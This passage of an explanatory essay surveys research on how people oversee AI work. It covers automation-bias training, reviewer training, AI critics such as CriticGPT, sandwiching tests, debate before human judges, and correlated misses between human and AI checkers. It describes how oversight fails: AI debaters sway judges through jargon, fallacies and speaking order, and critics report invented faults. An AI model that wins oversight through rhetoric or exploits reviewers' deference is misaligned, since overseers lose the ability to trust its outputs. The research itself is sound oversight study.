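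Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that institutions take years to change while models improve within months, so a curriculum designed around today's models will arrive after newer ones have replaced them. A program could help by looking for new error patterns whenever a new model comes out. But the program needs a large set of tasks with known answers, which is much easier to get for exam questions than for an agent's market reports.

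### Letting people experience a failure

Training people to check claims against their sources may stay useful longer than training them to spot one model's errors, since checking makes sense whichever model produced the claim. One approach is to let trainees see the agent fail before they have to rely on it.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault when something broke. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also gave no alarm or diagnosis for two of the ten faults in training.

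In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group failed to notice in time. The warned students had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning. An AI literacy course that only tells people AI makes mistakes may have as little effect as that warning.

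The students who had experienced failures also looked at more data while the aid reported no fault, about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the other students. So they had more evidence, and weren't just more willing to object.

What they learned didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check more when the aid was silent. Similarly, a reviewer who has once caught an agent inventing a source may start checking its sources but still trust its arithmetic.

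The benefit may also fade. For Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, 88 students used a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. But nearly all of the difference came from the shorter sessions:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
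|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

These numbers are too small to show whether the effect wore off or lasted two hours, though students who had seen an early failure kept checking slightly more of the relevant data throughout.

Experiencing an automation failure clearly helped some people catch the next one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this field, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is too pessimistic if it means that training never helps. But experiencing a failure didn't protect everyone. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had looked at all the data they needed to reject it, and four of those five couldn't properly report what they had seen.

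The students in both experiments had also spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. Experiencing a failure gave them a reason to use that knowledge. Someone who didn't know what a blocked valve does to the oxygen level could look at every reading and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

### A day's training for peer reviewers

Schroter and colleagues ran one of the few large trials of reviewer training. They randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to a one-day workshop, a self-study package or no training. The training covered what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial. Everyone reviewed one paper beforehand, and those who stayed in the study reviewed a second paper two or three months after the training and a third about six months later. The researchers planted nine major errors in the papers.

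| | Self-study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Training at first helped reviewers find about one more error, but even the best group missed nearly two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers had narrowed, mostly because the untrained reviewers had improved, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which reviewed ten trials, reports 3.25 errors found by trained reviewers and 2.7 by untrained ones. These figures come from one trial and nearly match Schroter and colleagues' results for the third paper, so they are probably the same data rather than independent support.

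The effect on reviewers' willingness to reject papers lasted longer. After the self-study package, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of untrained reviewers. Training may mainly have made people more critical, but the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good papers, because every paper in it deserved rejection.

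Any test of an AI literacy course, or of practice at spotting invented facts, needs to include sound work to show whether people have become better at recognising errors or only more suspicious. Suppose people flag 40% of false claims and 10% of true ones before a course, and 60% and 22% afterwards. Their catch rate has risen by half, but d′, which measures how well they tell false claims from true ones, is about 1.03 both times. They have only become more suspicious, and their employer will find that they also reject more than twice as much good work.

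These peer reviewers weren't novices, and the result for less experienced people may be more encouraging. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that early-career researchers with some training and an online checking tool were better than journals' usual review process at spotting badly reported clinical trials. The tool was based on a reporting standard, which lists what a paper should contain, so it may have helped them notice omissions. However, the study doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the training.

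### Showing novices where experts look

Experts read selectively, so novices might find more errors if they could see where experts look. Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *GazePrinter*. They tracked the eyes of five experienced Java programmers reading a multi-file project, then added visual cues to a code editor to guide novices to the same places. Half of the 40 novices had the cues while working on that project, and all of them then worked on a second project without cues.

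Novices who had the cues went through the files in an order closer to the experts' (p = 0.021) and opened about two files on average instead of three. They also seemed to keep some of this approach in the second project.

But they did no better at the tasks, such as making a table show only a book's first author, and any savings in time or mental effort could be due to chance. Kuang and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment with 62 people, in which highlighting the structure of code changed eye movements but not understanding. This makes sense if experts look at a line because they expect something of it, since the cues show where to look but not what to expect. Similarly, the physicists that Chi and colleagues studied inferred more than novices did from the same words.

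Seeing where others looked might still help people find errors. Kuang and colleagues cite an experiment with 39 people in which such guidance made code review more efficient, but they didn't test error detection themselves. In their study, novices who saw the cues rated their understanding of the first project at 5.1 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). If it is real, the cues made people feel they understood the code better without helping them work with it, which might lead a reviewer to stop checking too soon.

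## Giving non-experts tools and AI critics to check with

The gaze cues showed novices where experts had looked, but not what might be wrong there. An AI critic can point to a line and describe a possible fault. The novice then has to decide whether the critic is right, which may take the knowledge she lacks.

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how people can supervise an AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. Much of the research on it is about training models on human ratings, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept an agent's report has the same difficulty.

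### The sandwich test

If nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether a method of overseeing it succeeded. In 2021, Cotra suggested testing oversight methods on tasks that some people can judge. Non-experts work with the model using the method being tested, and experts score the result. Researchers call this test sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the method is good if the non-experts get nearly as much out of the model as experts would.

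In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model about a factual question answered correctly less often. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

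That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any checking. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows 20 of the answers, including ten that the model gets wrong. Together they get 80. The ten extra correct answers come from what the person already knew, and that knowledge will add less as models improve. The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

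In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions with two options each, and the model was right about exactly three of the four. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% by accepting its answer every time.

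Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others on questions that the model got wrong, but their overall advantage (73% against 69%) could be due to chance. They also moved less towards the model's answers in general, so the arguments may mostly have made them more sceptical. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

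### A critic that lists faults

An AI critic receives a task and a finished answer, and writes a list of possible faults, each attached to the passage it concerns. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained one for code, called CriticGPT:

1. Contractors put a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug.
2. A model wrote several critiques of the code.
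3. The contractors ranked the critiques.
4. OpenAI trained the critic on these rankings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Planting the bugs made the ranking much easier, because the contractors could see which critiques identified the bug without finding it themselves.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. The contractors made fewer comments than the critic and sometimes didn't know the software library. But the critic also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones, much as a lower threshold for reporting errors raises both catches and false alarms.

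When contractors started from the critic's list and edited it, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. So they helped mainly by rejecting false objections, which requires knowing Python. The experiment didn't test whether a novice could do this. It also used short pieces of code and a model long out of date.

A newer critic, which looks for mistakes in published AI research, still raises false objections. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes the critic flagged, or 83%. In a separate test, the critic found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

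### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

Another option is to have people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI that searched the web judged whether each sentence was accurate and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for human raters.

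The AI had low confidence in its answers for 280 of the sentences. It got only 60.5% of these right, while a majority vote of the raters got 71.3% right. Using the raters' answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly inflated because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. That implies they judged about 85% of the doubtful sentences correctly. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them over-rely on the AI, much as explanations did for lay people judging moles. But the evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, and the kinds of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer began to make their judgments worse.

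### A debate before a human judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognise it when the opposing AI pointed it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debate helps non-experts answer questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each judge first chose an answer and rated their confidence. Two copies of the same model then argued for different answers over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Both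 wrote at the same time in each round and could see only the earlier rounds. The judge then read the debate and chose again.

Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

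The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. There were only about 90 of them, so their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the result with a single adviser. The evidence is stronger when the analysis includes people who saw a debate and then discussed it with other judges. Accuracy is then 61.3%, though the discussion itself didn't improve it.

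Judges who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain slightly more from debate, though this could be chance. All were non-experts, so the study doesn't show how expertise changes the benefit. Debate might also lead a knowledgeable judge to abandon a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85% to 79%, though this could also be chance (p = 0.07), and another model improved.

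A skilled debater may also win through rhetoric, even when wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or undue emphasis on early information. The rewriting moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric not selected in this way would probably have less effect.

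People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in a given story, so two of the stories may have been easier. If the two groups were of similar size, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing.

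Judges who focused on physical evidence when explaining their decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but nobody has tested this.

### What AI reviewers find and people miss

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 graduate-student statistics projects. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their comments. Four versions of a Claude agent, each with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports and code.

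Each of the four agents found 32% to 36% of the problems that people had found. The agents were good at finding code that ran normally but calculated the wrong thing. In one disease model, the number of people losing immunity should have depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four agents caught this error, which the human reviewers missed. Human reviewers usually don't read and run the code, so they may have missed such errors for lack of time rather than ability.

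People found 271 problems that none of the four agents caught. More than half concerned the interpretation of results or the argument, such as whether the conclusions followed from the evidence or whether the type of model suited the question. Some of these were method errors. More detailed instructions changed which problems the agents looked for, but didn't clearly increase the share of human-found problems they caught.

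Most of the agents' findings matched no human finding, and Lee and colleagues verified only selected examples. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how often such findings are right. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

The scientists rated 82% to 86% of the three AI reviewers' criticisms as correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for its worst. The AIs' correct criticisms were more often important than the human reviewers'. However, the AIs could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have led them to leave out weaker ones. No human reviewer had raised 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct, so AI reviewers find real problems that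 experts miss.

AI reviewers, like people, have trouble catching omissions. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, every system missed the same seven, all of which were deletions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures. AI reviewers also report that something is missing when it is in the paper. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained about this 37 times.

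### When two checkers miss the same errors

The value of adding a critic depends on whether it catches the errors that the person misses. The chance that an error gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(critic misses, given that the person missed)

Suppose a person misses 50% of errors and an AI critic misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the critic also misses 40% of the errors that got past the person, so 20% get past both. But if the person also misses everything the critic misses, 40% get past both, the same as with the critic alone.

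*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this reasoning to laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, together they miss only 6%, provided their misses are independent. Radpour warns that the misses stop being independent when people defer to the AI. A reviewer who stops reading because the critic found nothing will miss everything the critic missed, even if she would have caught half of it herself.

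Litvak's results show that AI reviewers can miss the same errors. All 11 systems in the results table missed the same seven errors out of 100. Multiplying their miss rates gives an expected number of only 0.02 if their misses had been independent. Some errors were probably hard for every system, and several of the systems were versions of the same model. Combining different models uncovered additional errors, but running one model three times did not.

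Kim and colleagues also found much more overlap among AI reviewers than among human ones. When they paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of pairs from two AIs made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. The AIs' shorter lists exaggerate this difference, but it is still threefold after adjusting for length. A typical AI criticism then had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a typical human criticism had about 0.3 in another person's. A second AI reviewer therefore probably adds less than the first, and an agent asked to check its own work may add even less.

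### Objections that a novice can judge

Even a critic that finds different errors helps only if the reviewer acts on its sound objections. Suppose an agent's report contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong. A critic objects to six of the wrong claims and nine of the correct ones. The reviewer then changes every claim where she accepts the objection:

| Reviewer | Wrong claims changed | Correct claims changed | Share of changes that were justified |
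|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who accepts 90% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones | 5.4 | 0.9 | 86% |
| Novice who accepts half at random | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| Novice who accepts them all | 6 | 9 | 40% |

If the novice can't tell sound objections from unsound ones, she adds nothing to the critic's judgment, and only 40% of her changes will be justified, however many objections she accepts.

Some objections are much easier for a novice to judge than others. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air quality for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The paper described the correction over several lines, so a novice who searched for it could have rejected the objection. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its results. A novice who checked the paper would have found the details missing and the objection convincing, but a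 physicist knew that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, normally keeps such material internal.

A critic will therefore probably help a novice more if each objection comes with a check she can do herself. For the running total that ignored refunds, the critic could suggest testing it with a charge and an equal refund. The novice could then see that the total was wrong without trusting the critic or reading the code.

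A novice can pass the remaining objections to an expert. In the example, the expert would have to check at most 15 claims instead of 100, which could make expert review affordable. But she would never see the four wrong claims the critic missed unless she also checked some of the claims it didn't flag.
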